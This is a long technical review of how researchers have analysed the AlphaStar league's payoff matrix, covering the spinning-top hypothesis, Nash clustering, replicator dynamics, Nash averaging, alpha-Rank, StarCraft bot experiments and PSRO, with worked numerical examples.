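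Neighbouring copies of a main agent may also have formed few cycles because they were so similar. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024), a mathematical study, finds that populations of increasingly similar competitors tend towards a strict ranking when results change smoothly with the way they play. Among players that differ only slightly, the result depends mainly on how far each has moved in the direction that currently improves play, so they can be ranked by that distance. This could have kept cycles rare among neighbouring main agents even if the league had done nothing to prevent them, but it is a less convincing explanation for copies saved weeks apart. Exploiters were less alike because resets sent them in different directions.

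Other analyses of the matrix give similar results. In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) compared games by drawing each as a network of strategies with arrows towards the better ones. The AlphaStar league was close to games with a strong ranking and far from rock-paper-scissors. In *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) used a classification of two-by-two games to summarise the league's 888 players. They found mostly dominance, where one option is better whatever the opponent chooses, with a significant cyclic part.

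### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that this mixture of ranking and cycles is typical of the games people like to play. Several of them worked at DeepMind, and Czarnecki had helped build AlphaStar. They argue that people keep playing a game if practice lets them beat less experienced players, and if it offers several styles that are about equally good overall but each do well against some styles and badly against others. Among the best players, style matters less and skill decides most games. There is also little variety among the weakest players, because losing to everyone takes deliberate effort.

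Cycling among strategies of similar strength is most common at middling strength and less common among the weakest and strongest strategies, so a plot with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width has the shape of a spinning top.

Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering to measure the width. It groups the strategies in a payoff matrix by calculating one equilibrium after another. The matrix below adds two more invented strategies to the three openings. The expert beats every other strategy, and the clumsy rush is a badly executed early attack that still catches a fast economy unprepared. Entries are again the percentage of games that the row strategy wins.

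| | Expert | Early attack | Fast economy | Early defence | Clumsy rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Early attack | 20 | 50 | 70 | 30 | 80 |
| Fast economy | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Early defence | 20 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Clumsy rush | 10 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50 |

Since the expert beats everyone, the equilibrium of the full matrix is to play the expert every time, and the expert alone forms the top cluster. Once the expert is removed, the equilibrium gives a third of its weight to each of the three openings. The clumsy rush gets no weight, because it wins only (20 + 60 + 20) / 3 = 33% of games against that mixture. The three openings therefore form the second cluster, and the clumsy rush forms the last. The cluster sizes from top to bottom are 1, 3 and 1, so this small example has the spinning-top shape, widest in the middle. If a matrix has several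 equilibria, Czarnecki and colleagues take the one that spreads its weight most evenly, so the procedure always gives the same clusters.

The ranking applies to whole clusters. A higher cluster always at least breaks even against a lower one, as measured by relative population performance. An individual strategy can still beat a member of a higher cluster, as the clumsy rush beats fast economy here.

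### A guarantee of progress

Nash clustering leads to a theorem about training. If a population contains every member of some cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to a higher cluster.

The proof is by contradiction. If the new strategy belonged to a lower cluster, it would still have been in the matrix when the procedure calculated the equilibrium that defines the full cluster. No strategy in the matrix at that point can win more than half its games against the equilibrium. But a strategy that beats every member of a cluster also beats every mixture of them, including the equilibrium. The new strategy can't belong to the same cluster either, because it would have to beat itself.

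In the example, an agent that trains only against fast economy could become the clumsy rush. It would beat fast economy more often but do worse against nearly everyone else. An agent that must beat all three openings can only become the expert. Czarnecki and colleagues see this as a reason for AlphaStar's exploiters, which help fill in the strategies around the main agents' current level. They also suggest that starting from human play reduced the need for variety, because imitation puts agents above the widest part of the spinning top.

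The theorem is hard to apply to an actual league. Nobody can list every possible strategy in StarCraft II, so nobody can check whether a population contains a complete cluster, and discovering a new strategy may change the clusters. AlphaStar's main agents also joined the league on a fixed schedule, whether or not they beat everyone in it. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, add that the guarantee covers only a single step, because the population may no longer contain any complete cluster after the new strategy replaces an old one.

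### Why very long cycles must exist

The hypothesis implies that the wide middle of a game contains very long cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that StarCraft II has such cycles, using strategies that signal to each other and then win or lose on purpose.

The construction starts with any table that lists the intended winner of each pairing of strategies. Each strategy has a number, which its player spells out in binary at the start of a game through harmless actions that the opponent can see. Both players then look up the pairing in the table, and one plays to win while the other plays to lose. Two bits give four strategies, numbered 0 to 3, and in the table 1 might beat 0, 2 beat 1, 3 beat 2 and 0 beat 3. With n bits there are 2ⁿ strategies, and a table can arrange all of them in one cycle. The only requirement is that both players can finish signalling while either can still win.

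The estimate for modern video games is based on 60 actions a second and one bit per action. Ten minutes then allow 60 × 60 × 10 = 36,000 bits, which gives a cycle length with almost 11,000 digits. AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 2,640 in ten minutes, which at one bit each gives a cycle length with 795 digits. Neither figure is a maximum, because a single action could carry more than one bit. But both calculations use the whole ten minutes for signalling and leave no time to win or lose.

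The proof depends on almost nothing specific to StarCraft, so the exact figure hardly matters. The same reasoning applies to noughts and crosses, where players can exchange 5.58 bits and any table of results for 47 strategies is possible. The cycles exist because the losing player cooperates, not because one strategy counters another in the way early defence counters early attack. A player who ignored the signals and simply tried to win would not follow the table. Czarnecki and colleagues describe these strategies as very weak and unlikely to appear in human play. The theorem shows that long cycles are possible, but not how often the strategies that people or trained agents use will form one.

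### How the training shaped the plot

Czarnecki and colleagues examined eight small board games and the AlphaStar league to find out what shape games have in practice. For each board game, they created 2,000 agents from standard search programs, varying how far ahead the programs looked and how they made random choices. Some agents tried to lose. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 agents per game, and all eight games showed the spinning-top shape.

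Other games did not have the spinning-top shape. In Blotto, where players secretly divide a set of units among several fields, the clusters kept growing towards the top. The hypothesis can therefore fail, which makes the positive results more informative. Still, the shape can arise for reasons unrelated to any particular game. The authors found it in artificial payoff matrices, which they generated by giving each strategy a random strength and adding random advantages in individual pairings. Most of the random strengths were close to average, so most cycles formed there.

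The league's matrix also had a spinning-top shape, but the authors had no control over which strategies it contained. In an appendix, they warn that they are studying the geometry induced by AlphaStar, which is not necessarily that of StarCraft II. They also note that none of AlphaStar's agents tried to lose, so a fair sample of its strategies ought to look like a cone, widest among the weakest players, with no narrow bottom.

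The bottom is narrow because of the order in which the players trained. The earliest players faced opponents that had trained to beat them, but had never trained against those opponents, so they lost to nearly everyone, much as if they had been trying to lose. Variety grew once exploiters began to join the league, which widened the middle. Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that the shape is slightly warped, and they would expect the cone if weak strategies could be sampled more evenly.

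The same reasoning raises doubts about the narrow top, although the appendix does not extend it that far. The last main agents had trained against all earlier players, and then the league stopped. No later exploiter was trained to find their weaknesses, and no later main agent could replace them as newer players had replaced player 40. Some narrowing at the top would therefore appear even if StarCraft II had as many counters at the highest level as lower down. In a plot of the league, a player's height partly reflects when it joined. To separate age from strength, researchers would need strategies that they had not selected for beating one another.

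### Evidence from human games

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang objected that the original study had used only artificial strategies, which may differ in style from human ones, so they later tested the hypothesis on human chess games. They sampled games from online databases, drawing on more than a billion records, and treated each band of player ratings as one strategy. The largest Nash clusters and the most three-way cycles both appeared between ratings of 1300 and 1700, with less cycling above and below, as the hypothesis predicts.

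The method may account for part of that pattern. Each rating band averages over many people with different styles, so a cycle among bands is not the same as a cycle among chess styles. Where players from two bands had never met, the researchers filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which never produces cycles. Such gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, and cycles were most numerous in the range with the most players.

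A strategy that beats all the others cannot be part of a cycle, and neither can one that loses to all the others, so the number of cycles must fall to zero at both extremes in any game.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to Xiangqi (Chinese chess) in *JiangJun* and again found the most cycling at middling ratings. They had only about 10,000 games, so Elo's predictions probably filled more of the matrix. They also found a cycle among three versions of one agent trained by self-play, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. Each pair played at least 100 games. If the number was close to 100, the 54% result could easily be chance, since an evenly matched player would win at least 54% of the games about a quarter of the time.

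The closest comparison for StarCraft II comes from Bertrand and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original hypothesis. They asked how far results fit a single ranking, and did not test for a spinning top. Their method gives each player two numbers, u and v, and the chance that player i beats player j rises with uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ. If v is the same for everyone, this is Elo. If each player is plotted as a point (u, v), the model describes a ranking when the points all lie to one side of the origin, and a cycle when they surround it.

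By this measure the AlphaStar matrix is mostly transitive. The researchers then analysed 1.7 million tournament games among about 20,000 human StarCraft players and 4.7 million online chess games. StarCraft was again mostly transitive, but less so than chess, even when they included only pairs with more than 200 recorded games.

Like the league results, the human data show a strong ranking, but they compare people, and a person can use many strategies. Two players who both choose among the three openings at random will each win about half their games, even though the openings form a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues also combined each player's games regardless of race. Cycles between openings or races could therefore be common in human play and still have little effect on these results.

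## Evolutionary analysis of strategy populations

Researchers have applied evolutionary ideas to the AlphaStar league in two ways. Some describe its training as an evolutionary algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates and favours the better ones. Whether this description is accurate depends on what DeepMind's system did. Others rank the finished players, without changing them, by asking which would become common if successful strategies spread at the expense of unsuccessful ones. This ranking needs only a payoff matrix, so it works equally well for neural networks and hand-written bots.

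### The league as an evolutionary algorithm

*AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective* (Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius, 2019) connects AlphaStar to three ideas from evolutionary computing: Lamarckian evolution, competitive co-evolution and quality diversity. It covers the version that DeepMind presented in January 2019, whose final agent was a Nash equilibrium mixture of league players. The league that produced the Grandmaster agents later that year worked differently, and Lamarckian evolution and quality diversity describe it less well.

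Lamarckian evolution takes its name from Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The January league used a machine-learning version called population-based training. Several networks learn at the same time, and the system periodically compares some of them. It copies the winner's parameters over the loser's, so the loser inherits what the winner has learned. The loser also receives a slightly altered copy of the winner's training settings, such as its learning rate.

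Little of this remained in the final league. Each main agent started from an imitation network and trained continuously, and the published procedure never replaces a losing agent's parameters with a winner's. An exploiter that restarted returned to the imitation network and lost everything it had learned since, which is close to the opposite of Lamarckian inheritance. The frozen copies kept their skills, but no new agents were trained from them.

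In competitive co-evolution, candidates are tested against one another, so the test becomes harder as they improve. Arulkumaran and colleagues treat self-play as a narrow case, in which a candidate meets only itself and its predecessors. They cite Daniel Hillis's 1990 work, which improved a simulated evolutionary search by letting "parasites" evolve alongside the solutions. AlphaStar's exploiters served a similar purpose, as DeepMind used them to put pressure on the main agents. The comparison fits the final league better than the January one. DeepMind's tests support it, because main agents became stronger when exploiters trained alongside them.

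Even so, the league differed from most evolutionary algorithms, in which better candidates leave more descendants. A league player that beat a main agent did not reproduce but faced that agent more often, because the matchmaking favoured difficult opponents. Selection influenced whom the agents played, while reinforcement learning made all the changes to their networks.

Quality-diversity algorithms look for solutions that are good and also different from one another. They need a measure of quality, which here is winning, and a description of behaviour that distinguishes kinds of solution. In the January league, that description came from the agents' individual objectives, such as building more of a certain unit. Arulkumaran and colleagues say that changing such objectives during training is relatively new for a quality-diversity algorithm.

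The final league had no such objectives. Its variety came from the exploiters and from z, a summary of a human player's build order and units. z is the kind of behaviour description that Arulkumaran and colleagues had suggested extracting from human data, but the league did not use it to sort players or to decide which ones to keep. It saved copies of players without measuring whether they played differently from those it already had.

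DeepMind also stopped using a mixture as the final agent. In January, the system drew a player from the equilibrium before each match, so an opponent could face several strategies. In the later online games, one main agent played each race, and the rest of the population affected the games only through that agent's training.

### Replicator dynamics

To study finished players, researchers often start with replicator dynamics, a set of equations from evolutionary biology. Imagine a very large population in which every member always plays the same opening and meets random opponents. An opening's share of the population grows if it wins more often than the population average, and shrinks if it wins less often. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, give the equation for a single population as

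dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx],

where xᵢ is the share of strategy i, A is the payoff matrix, (Ax)ᵢ is the strategy's average result against the population, and xᵀAx is the average result of the whole population.

Of the three invented openings from earlier, early attack wins 70% of its games against fast economy, fast economy wins 70% against early defence, and early defence wins 70% against early attack. Suppose early attack's share of the population is 0.5, fast economy's is 0.3 and early defence's is 0.2. Early attack then wins 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.52 of its games. The population average is always 0.50, because every game has one winner and one loser.

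| | Share | Win rate against the population | Difference from average | Growth term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early attack | 0.5 | 0.52 | +0.02 | +0.010 |
| Fast economy | 0.3 | 0.44 | −0.06 | −0.018 |
| Early defence | 0.2 | 0.54 | +0.04 | +0.008 |

Early defence has the best win rate, but early attack gains share slightly faster at first because more of the population already plays it. As fast economy becomes rarer, early attack meets fewer of its easiest opponents, and early defence overtakes it. Fast economy then recovers by beating early defence, and the cycle starts again.

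The shares never settle. In this game the three differences from the average always add up to zero, which keeps the product of the shares constant, here at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. At the Nash equilibrium, where a third of the population plays each opening, the product would be 1/27, or about 0.037, so the population can never reach it. Each share swings between about 18% and 52%. Their long-run averages approach one third, but the population may be far from those averages at any moment.

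Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, review results showing that standard evolutionary dynamics generally do not converge to equilibria that mix several strategies, even in zero-sum games. A population in which people or programs copy winners may therefore not end up playing the equilibrium mixture, even though no opponent can exploit that mixture.

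The equations can also describe one learner instead of a population, with xᵢ as the probability that the learner chooses strategy i. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) reviews formal links between replicator dynamics and simple forms of reinforcement learning. AlphaStar's league differs from this model because its agents did not choose from a fixed list of openings. Their training adjusted large networks and could produce new ways of playing, whereas in replicator dynamics a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. Under these equations, a population that starts without early defence, the counter to early attack, will end up playing only early attack.

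### Copies and Nash averaging

A ranking method also has to handle repeated strategies. The previous section showed that a second copy of fast economy changes the other openings' average results. With three copies, early attack averages (50 + 3 × 70 + 30) / 5 = 58% against the five players in the pool, including itself. Each copy of fast economy averages 50%, and early defence averages 42%. A league could create this 16-point gap between early attack and early defence just by saving its fast-economy agent more often.

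The equilibrium can still give each type of opening one third of the weight. Fast economy's third can be split among its copies in any way, so there are many equilibria. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible. Each copy of fast economy then gets one ninth, while early attack and early defence keep one third each.

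Their method, Nash averaging, rates every player by its expected result against this equilibrium. It measures results between two players in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the win probability. The log-odds are 0 for an even match and about 0.85 for a 70% win rate. All five players in the example receive a rating of zero, which is correct because no opening is better overall. If the results form a strict ranking, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the best player, and the others receive negative ratings according to how badly they lose to it. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding exact copies of a player never changes the ratings of the other players.

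The drawback of this protection is that the equilibrium determines which opponents matter, and the user cannot change that. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that a rating may then depend on only a few tests even when far more data are available. A StarCraft researcher might want common human openings to count for more than an exploiter's unusual attack, but Nash averaging provides no way to specify this. Its ratings also depend on the pool, as all ratings do, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that bad data will produce bad ratings.

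The equilibrium weights can also change abruptly. If early defence's win rate against early attack falls from 70% to 51% and the other results stay the same, the equilibrium gives early attack and early defence about 49% each, and fast economy the remaining 2%. If that win rate falls further to 49%, early attack beats both other openings and takes all the weight. This difference of two percentage points would take thousands of games to measure reliably.

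Errors in the estimated payoffs have a limited effect on how exploitable the mixture is. Tuyls and colleagues prove that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, a player who deviates from the estimated equilibrium can gain at most 2ε in the true game. In the example, if the true figure were 49%, an opponent could exploit the mixture calculated from 51% by only about one percentage point. An equilibrium calculated from noisy results can therefore be nearly unexploitable within the empirical game even if its weights are a poor guide to which players are best.

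*Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends protection against copies to games with any number of players and to games that are not zero-sum. An earlier extension of Nash averaging to such games did not guarantee that copies would have no effect. One-on-one StarCraft does not need this generality, but team games would.

The league's saved copies were not exact duplicates, because each main agent learned a little between saves. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a similar case with nearly redundant prompts. Its guarantee covers only exact copies, but the equilibrium ratings changed gradually even with 1,000 added prompts, while Elo ratings became increasingly distorted. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reported a less encouraging finding for algorithms that choose which results to collect while they build a ranking. After the researchers added near-copies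 of eight agents, errors in ranking the original eight generally rose, especially among the top three.

Near-copies can also make an equilibrium look more decisive than it is. Suppose a newer version of fast economy has the same results as the old one against the other openings but beats the old version in 51% of games. The new version then gets the opening's entire one-third weight, and the old version gets none. Earlier league players lost their weight in the same way when newer ones replaced them, so the loss shows that they had become redundant but is a poor measure of how much the newer players had improved.

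### How α-Rank works

Replicator dynamics are easy to plot for three or four strategies but not for hundreds. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) simplifies the evolutionary process so that nearly the whole population plays the same strategy at any given time. Occasionally a new strategy appears and either takes over the population or dies out. The method ranks strategies by how much time the population spends at each one in the long run.

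For a two-player symmetric game such as the example, the calculation starts with a population of m members who all play strategy σ. One of them then switches at random to strategy τ. Further switches are so rare that τ will have taken over or disappeared before the next one. In the meantime, members compare results in pairs and sometimes copy each other. Let Δ be the payoff of τ against σ minus the payoff of σ against τ. When a member playing σ compares itself with one playing τ, the probability that it copies τ is

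1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ)).

The parameter α sets the strength of selection. At α = 0, members ignore their results and copy half the time. At large α, they almost always copy the winner and almost never the loser.

The number of members playing τ can rise or fall by one at each step. The chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise is always e^(−αΔ), however many members play τ. The fixation probability, which is the chance that a single member playing τ eventually takes over, is therefore

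ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ) + e^(−2αΔ) + … + e^(−(m−1)αΔ)) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)).

If the two strategies are equally good, every term in the sum equals 1 and ρ is 1/m. For an opening that wins 70% of games, Δ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In a population of 50, this opening's chance of taking over is 2% at α = 0, about 4.5% at α = 0.1, 33% at α = 1 and 98% at α = 10. At α = 1, the losing opening has about a one in a billion chance of taking over.

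The next step puts these probabilities into a transition matrix. With n strategies, each of the other n − 1 is equally likely to appear next, so the probability of moving from strategy i to strategy j is

Cᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ / (n − 1),

and the population otherwise stays where it is. The stationary distribution π satisfies πC = π, which means that one more step leaves the long-run proportions unchanged. Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that there is only one such distribution when payoffs are finite, and they rank strategies by it. For the three openings, it gives one third to each.

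Unlike Nash averaging, α-Rank is sensitive to copies of a strategy. If there are three copies of fast economy, and selection is so strong that a winning newcomer always takes over and a losing one never does, a population playing early defence is three times as likely to change as one playing early attack. This is because three of the four possible newcomers beat early defence and only one beats early attack. The stationary distribution gives 3/7 to early attack, 3/7 to the copies together and 1/7 to early defence. The copies make early attack look stronger and early defence weaker, much as they do in a simple average.

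### Adding an opponent

Adding a new strategy to the pool can change a ranking even more than adding copies. The fourth opening from earlier, X, beats each of the original three in 60% of games, so it takes all the weight in the Nash equilibrium. In replicator dynamics, its share x grows at a rate of 0.1x(1 − x), so it takes over from any positive starting share. Under α-Rank with strong selection, the population also ends at X and stays there.

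A fifth strategy, Y, now enters the population. It beats X in 90% of games but loses to each of the three openings in 70%. Its simple average win rate against the five strategies, including itself, is (3 × 30 + 90 + 50) / 5 = 46%, so it looks weak. But it ends X's dominance, because Y beats X and the three openings beat Y.

The three openings can be treated as one group when finding the new equilibrium, since they have the same results against X and Y. The group scores 20 points above even against Y, Y scores 40 above even against X, and X scores 10 above even against the group. In a three-way cycle, each member's equilibrium weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives 20 for X, 10 for Y and 40 for the group. Dividing by the total of 70 gives X 2/7, Y 1/7 and the group 4/7, or 4/21 for each opening.

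α-Rank gives a different answer. With five strategies, each of the other four appears with probability 1/4. Under strong selection, the probabilities of moving from the strategy in the row to the one in the column are as follows.

| From | Early attack | Fast economy | Early defence | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early attack | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Fast economy | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
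| Early defence | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Y | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The population spends 3/7 of its time at X and 1/7 at each of the others. It stays at X for a long time because only one strategy can displace X, and it leaves Y quickly because three can displace Y.

X's share differs because the two methods use different information. The equilibrium depends on the size of each advantage, since a player must balance the risk of meeting each opponent. α-Rank with strong selection uses only which strategy wins each matchup and how many strategies can displace each one. If X beat the openings in 90% of games instead of 60%, α-Rank would still give it 3/7, but its equilibrium weight would fall from 2/7 to 1/5 because opponents would play Y more often to counter it. If the three openings were merged into one strategy, X's equilibrium weight would still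 be 2/7, but α-Rank would give X, Y and the opening one third each.

Neither set of weights directly measures strength. Nash averaging would rate all five strategies at zero, since they all have some weight in the equilibrium. It also uses log-odds, which would lower X's weight from 29% to about 25%. α-Rank ranks the strategies, but the order depends on α. With α = 1, a population of 50 spends about 22.0% of the time on each opening and 21.8% on X, so X is no longer first.

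A similar change happened with real Go programs. A comparison of seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program, found no cycles, but one appeared when researchers added Zen, a program from a different developer. Balduzzi and colleagues report that AlphaGo version A beat version B in 70% of games, B beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat A in 60%. The AlphaStar league contains only players from one training process, so adding an unrelated StarCraft program could also introduce a cycle.

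### The response graph of the league

α-Rank's transition matrix can also serve as a map. In a response graph, each strategy is a point, and arrows lead from it towards the strategies that do better against it. Some groups of strategies have no arrows leading out of the group, and within the group a path of arrows leads from every strategy to every other. These groups are called sink components. When X is the strongest strategy, it forms a sink component alone. After Y joins, all five strategies belong to one.

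α-Rank rests on the idea that sink components show where evolution will lead. Biggar and Shames strengthened that justification by proving that replicator dynamics always have long-run outcomes of a suitable kind, and that each outcome includes a sink component. In two-player zero-sum games, there is exactly one of each. But in a game like rock-paper-scissors, the long-run outcome includes every possible mixture. The theorem therefore supports the use of response graphs to find which strategies survive, but it does not single out weights such as 3/7 and 1/7. Those also depend on α-Rank's assumptions about how new strategies appear and spread.

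In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020), Omidshafiei and colleagues applied response graphs to 888 players from the final AlphaStar league, which the study placed close to games with a strong ranking. They built the graph from the payoff matrix, used the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to place players with similar relationships close together, and grouped nearby players into clusters. In a test on rock-paper-scissors with an extra copy of rock, this method put the two rocks in one cluster, so it can detect copies that would distort an average.

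The league formed six clusters. Three contained mostly players from early in training, which were generally the weakest. Another consisted mainly of specialised exploiters. The last two contained mostly league exploiters and main agents, with the main agents generally stronger. The researchers used only match results to form the clusters, yet the clusters largely matched the players' roles and ages. This suggests that DeepMind's different training rules produced players with different patterns of wins and losses.

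When the researchers removed the three weakest clusters and repeated the analysis, they found a series of progressively stronger groups and one outlier that clearly beat several of them. A payoff matrix cannot explain those wins. Only the recorded games could show whether the outlier used an unusual opening, controlled its units especially well, or was better in some other way.

The study's map of games also complicates the spinning-top hypothesis. Hex, noughts and crosses and Connect Four appeared together, as expected of games with that shape. Czarnecki and colleagues had placed the AlphaStar league in the same category, but it appeared elsewhere on the map, next to two artificial games with strong rankings. In the AlphaStar group, unlike in games such as Hex, the number of cycles was closely related to the strength of the strategies.

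Omidshafiei and colleagues caution that the AlphaStar players were trained to win, not to reveal the structure of StarCraft II, so the graph describes the players more than the game. In their Go example, the AlphaGo versions formed a simple ranking, but a deliberately varied sample of strategies for Go on a three-by-three board produced many cycles. AlphaGo played on a full-size board, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the sample and how much from the game. A similar study of StarCraft II would need a varied sample of full-game strategies, and there is no established way to produce one.

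### Studies of StarCraft bots and human players

Few researchers have published equilibrium or evolutionary analyses of StarCraft strategies outside the AlphaStar league, and the most detailed analyses concern Brood War bots. *Strategic Reasoning in Complex Zero-Sum Computer Games* (Tavares, 2018) expands on the experiments in "Rock, Paper, StarCraft". Tavares took eight Protoss bots from the 2015 AIIDE tournament, switched off their ability to learn between games, and ran 100 games between each pair on a single map.

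UAlbertaBot beat all seven other bots, so it would have taken all the weight in an equilibrium, as X did. Tavares removed it because it would have been the obvious choice in every match. He also removed Ximp, which beat all the others except UAlbertaBot, and SusanooTricks, which lost to every bot. The remaining five bots formed several cycles, which matter to a player choosing a bot only because the two strongest were removed.

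Tavares calculated a Nash equilibrium for the five bots but did not use α-Rank. The table below adds α-Rank results under strong selection, calculated from his payoff matrix. The first column gives each bot's average percentage of wins minus losses against the other four.

| Bot | Wins minus losses | Weight in equilibrium | Share under α-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xelnaga | +29.0 | 42% | 29% |
| CruzBot | +18.5 | 28% | 43% |
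| NUSBot | +2.5 | 0% | 10% |
| AIUR | −17.5 | 0% | 5% |
| Skynet | −32.5 | 30% | 14% |

Skynet had the worst average but received 30% of the equilibrium weight because it was the only one of the five bots that beat CruzBot. CruzBot beat the other three, so without Skynet it would take all the weight. α-Rank puts CruzBot first because only Skynet can displace it, and three bots beat Skynet, so populations do not stay there for long. Xelnaga has the best average, so someone who wanted to predict tournament results against this field would choose it, while someone worried about an opponent who anticipates the choice would use the equilibrium mixture.

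Tavares then tested twelve methods of choosing a bot before each match. Every pair of methods played 1,000 games, and the experiment was repeated 30 times. When the bots did not learn, the equilibrium mixture won about 50% of its games, as the theory predicts. A method that picked the best reply to the opponent's previous choice won 62%, mostly by exploiting opponents that repeated their choices.

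When the bots could learn from earlier games, the equilibrium mixture's win rate fell to about 41% and the best-reply method's fell to 24%. Both relied on the original payoff matrix, which no longer described the bots. For example, the best-reply method always chose NUSBot against an opponent that always chose Skynet. It won 94% of those games with learning off but only 32% with learning on, because Skynet learned to beat NUSBot. Minimax-Q, which kept updating its payoff estimates and recalculating its mixture, performed best, at about 65%. An equilibrium therefore protects a player only while the strategies behind the matrix stay the same, which is true of AlphaStar's frozen players but not of people or learning bots.

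There is even less evidence about human players. *State Evaluation and Opponent Modelling in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Erickson, 2014) examined how to use StarCraft replays to construct payoff matrices for build orders. No well-known study has tracked the popularity of human StarCraft openings over time and tested whether replicator dynamics or α-Rank predicts the changes.

Work on other games shows that parts of such a study are possible. Tuyls and colleagues built empirical games from people's play on Facebook of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide forces among several battlefields. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) analysed a matrix of results between 14 decks in a trading card game. It adjusted the matrix to make it constant-sum, checked all 16,383 possible combinations of decks, and found exactly one symmetric equilibrium. The Dragapult deck got no weight in the equilibrium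 because it scored about 46% against the equilibrium mixture.

StarCraft openings are harder to classify than card-game decks, because a card player fixes the deck before the match, while a StarCraft player can change plans after scouting. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of an opening from the skill of the people who choose it. With a reliable classification and dated replays, they could test the main assumption of replicator dynamics directly by checking whether an opening became more popular after it began to win more often than average.

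## The league's results as a test for training algorithms

Training a league of StarCraft II agents costs millions of dollars, so few researchers can afford to compare different ways of running a league. Some use a cheap substitute, a payoff matrix of results between 888 AlphaStar policies. They treat the matrix as a complete game with 888 strategies and measure how quickly an algorithm finds a mixture of them that is hard to exploit.

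Other researchers got the matrix through the spinning-top study, in which Czarnecki and colleagues ran simple learning experiments on payoff matrices from nine games, including the league's. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested a new algorithm on 28 matrices, which it credited to that study. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used the AlphaStar matrix again. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe the 888 policies as players from the final league, so these are probably all or nearly all of its "almost 900" players.

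The matrix covers 393,828 pairings, so researchers can reuse the results without playing the games again. Zhou and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine with two graphics cards.

### Policy-space response oracles

Most of the algorithms that researchers have tried on the matrix are versions of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response, usually reinforcement learning. PSRO starts with a small population, often a single random policy, and repeats four steps:

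1. Solve the empirical game between the policies in the population, which gives a mixture such as a Nash equilibrium.
2. Train a new policy as a best response to that mixture.
3. Add the new policy to the population.
4. Play matches between the new policy and the others to fill in the missing entries of the payoff matrix.

An example uses the three invented openings and X, which beats each of them in 60% of games. If PSRO starts with early attack and always finds the exact best response, it proceeds as follows.

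| Population | Equilibrium within the population | Best response among all four openings |
|---|---|---|
| Early attack | Early attack | Early defence, which wins 70% |
| Early attack, early defence | Early defence | Fast economy, which wins 70% |
| Early attack, early defence, fast economy | One third each | X, which wins 60% |
| All four | X | None wins more than 50% |

PSRO finds the equilibrium but adds every opening first, although X alone would have been enough. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge this worst case for double oracle, the older algorithm that PSRO generalises. Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but it may have to add every strategy first.

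Putting all the mixture's weight on the latest policy gives a form of self-play, and weighting all policies equally gives fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents may be unprepared for situations those opponents never create, so they gave every policy in the population a minimum chance of selection. AlphaStar's league followed a similar loop, but it weighted opponents by how often they won, and its main agents kept learning instead of starting again for each response.

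### Rewarding diversity

Perez Nieves and colleagues wanted PSRO to stop finding strategies that its population already contained. They describe each policy by its row of results, so two policies count as similar if they win and lose against the same opponents by similar amounts. If M is the population's payoff matrix and L = MMᵀ, their measure of diversity is

Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹) = Σ λ / (λ + 1),

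where the sum runs over the eigenvalues λ of L. It equals the expected size of a random sample of policies, drawn so that policies with similar rows rarely appear together. Each eigenvalue adds less than 1, so a new kind of difference usually raises the total more than exaggerating an old one.

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the three moves have a diversity of 1.5. Adding a fourth option that scores 0.4 on average against each of them raises it to 2.15. Adding a second copy of rock instead raises it to 1.67, so an exact copy increases measured diversity a little, but much less than a new strategy does.

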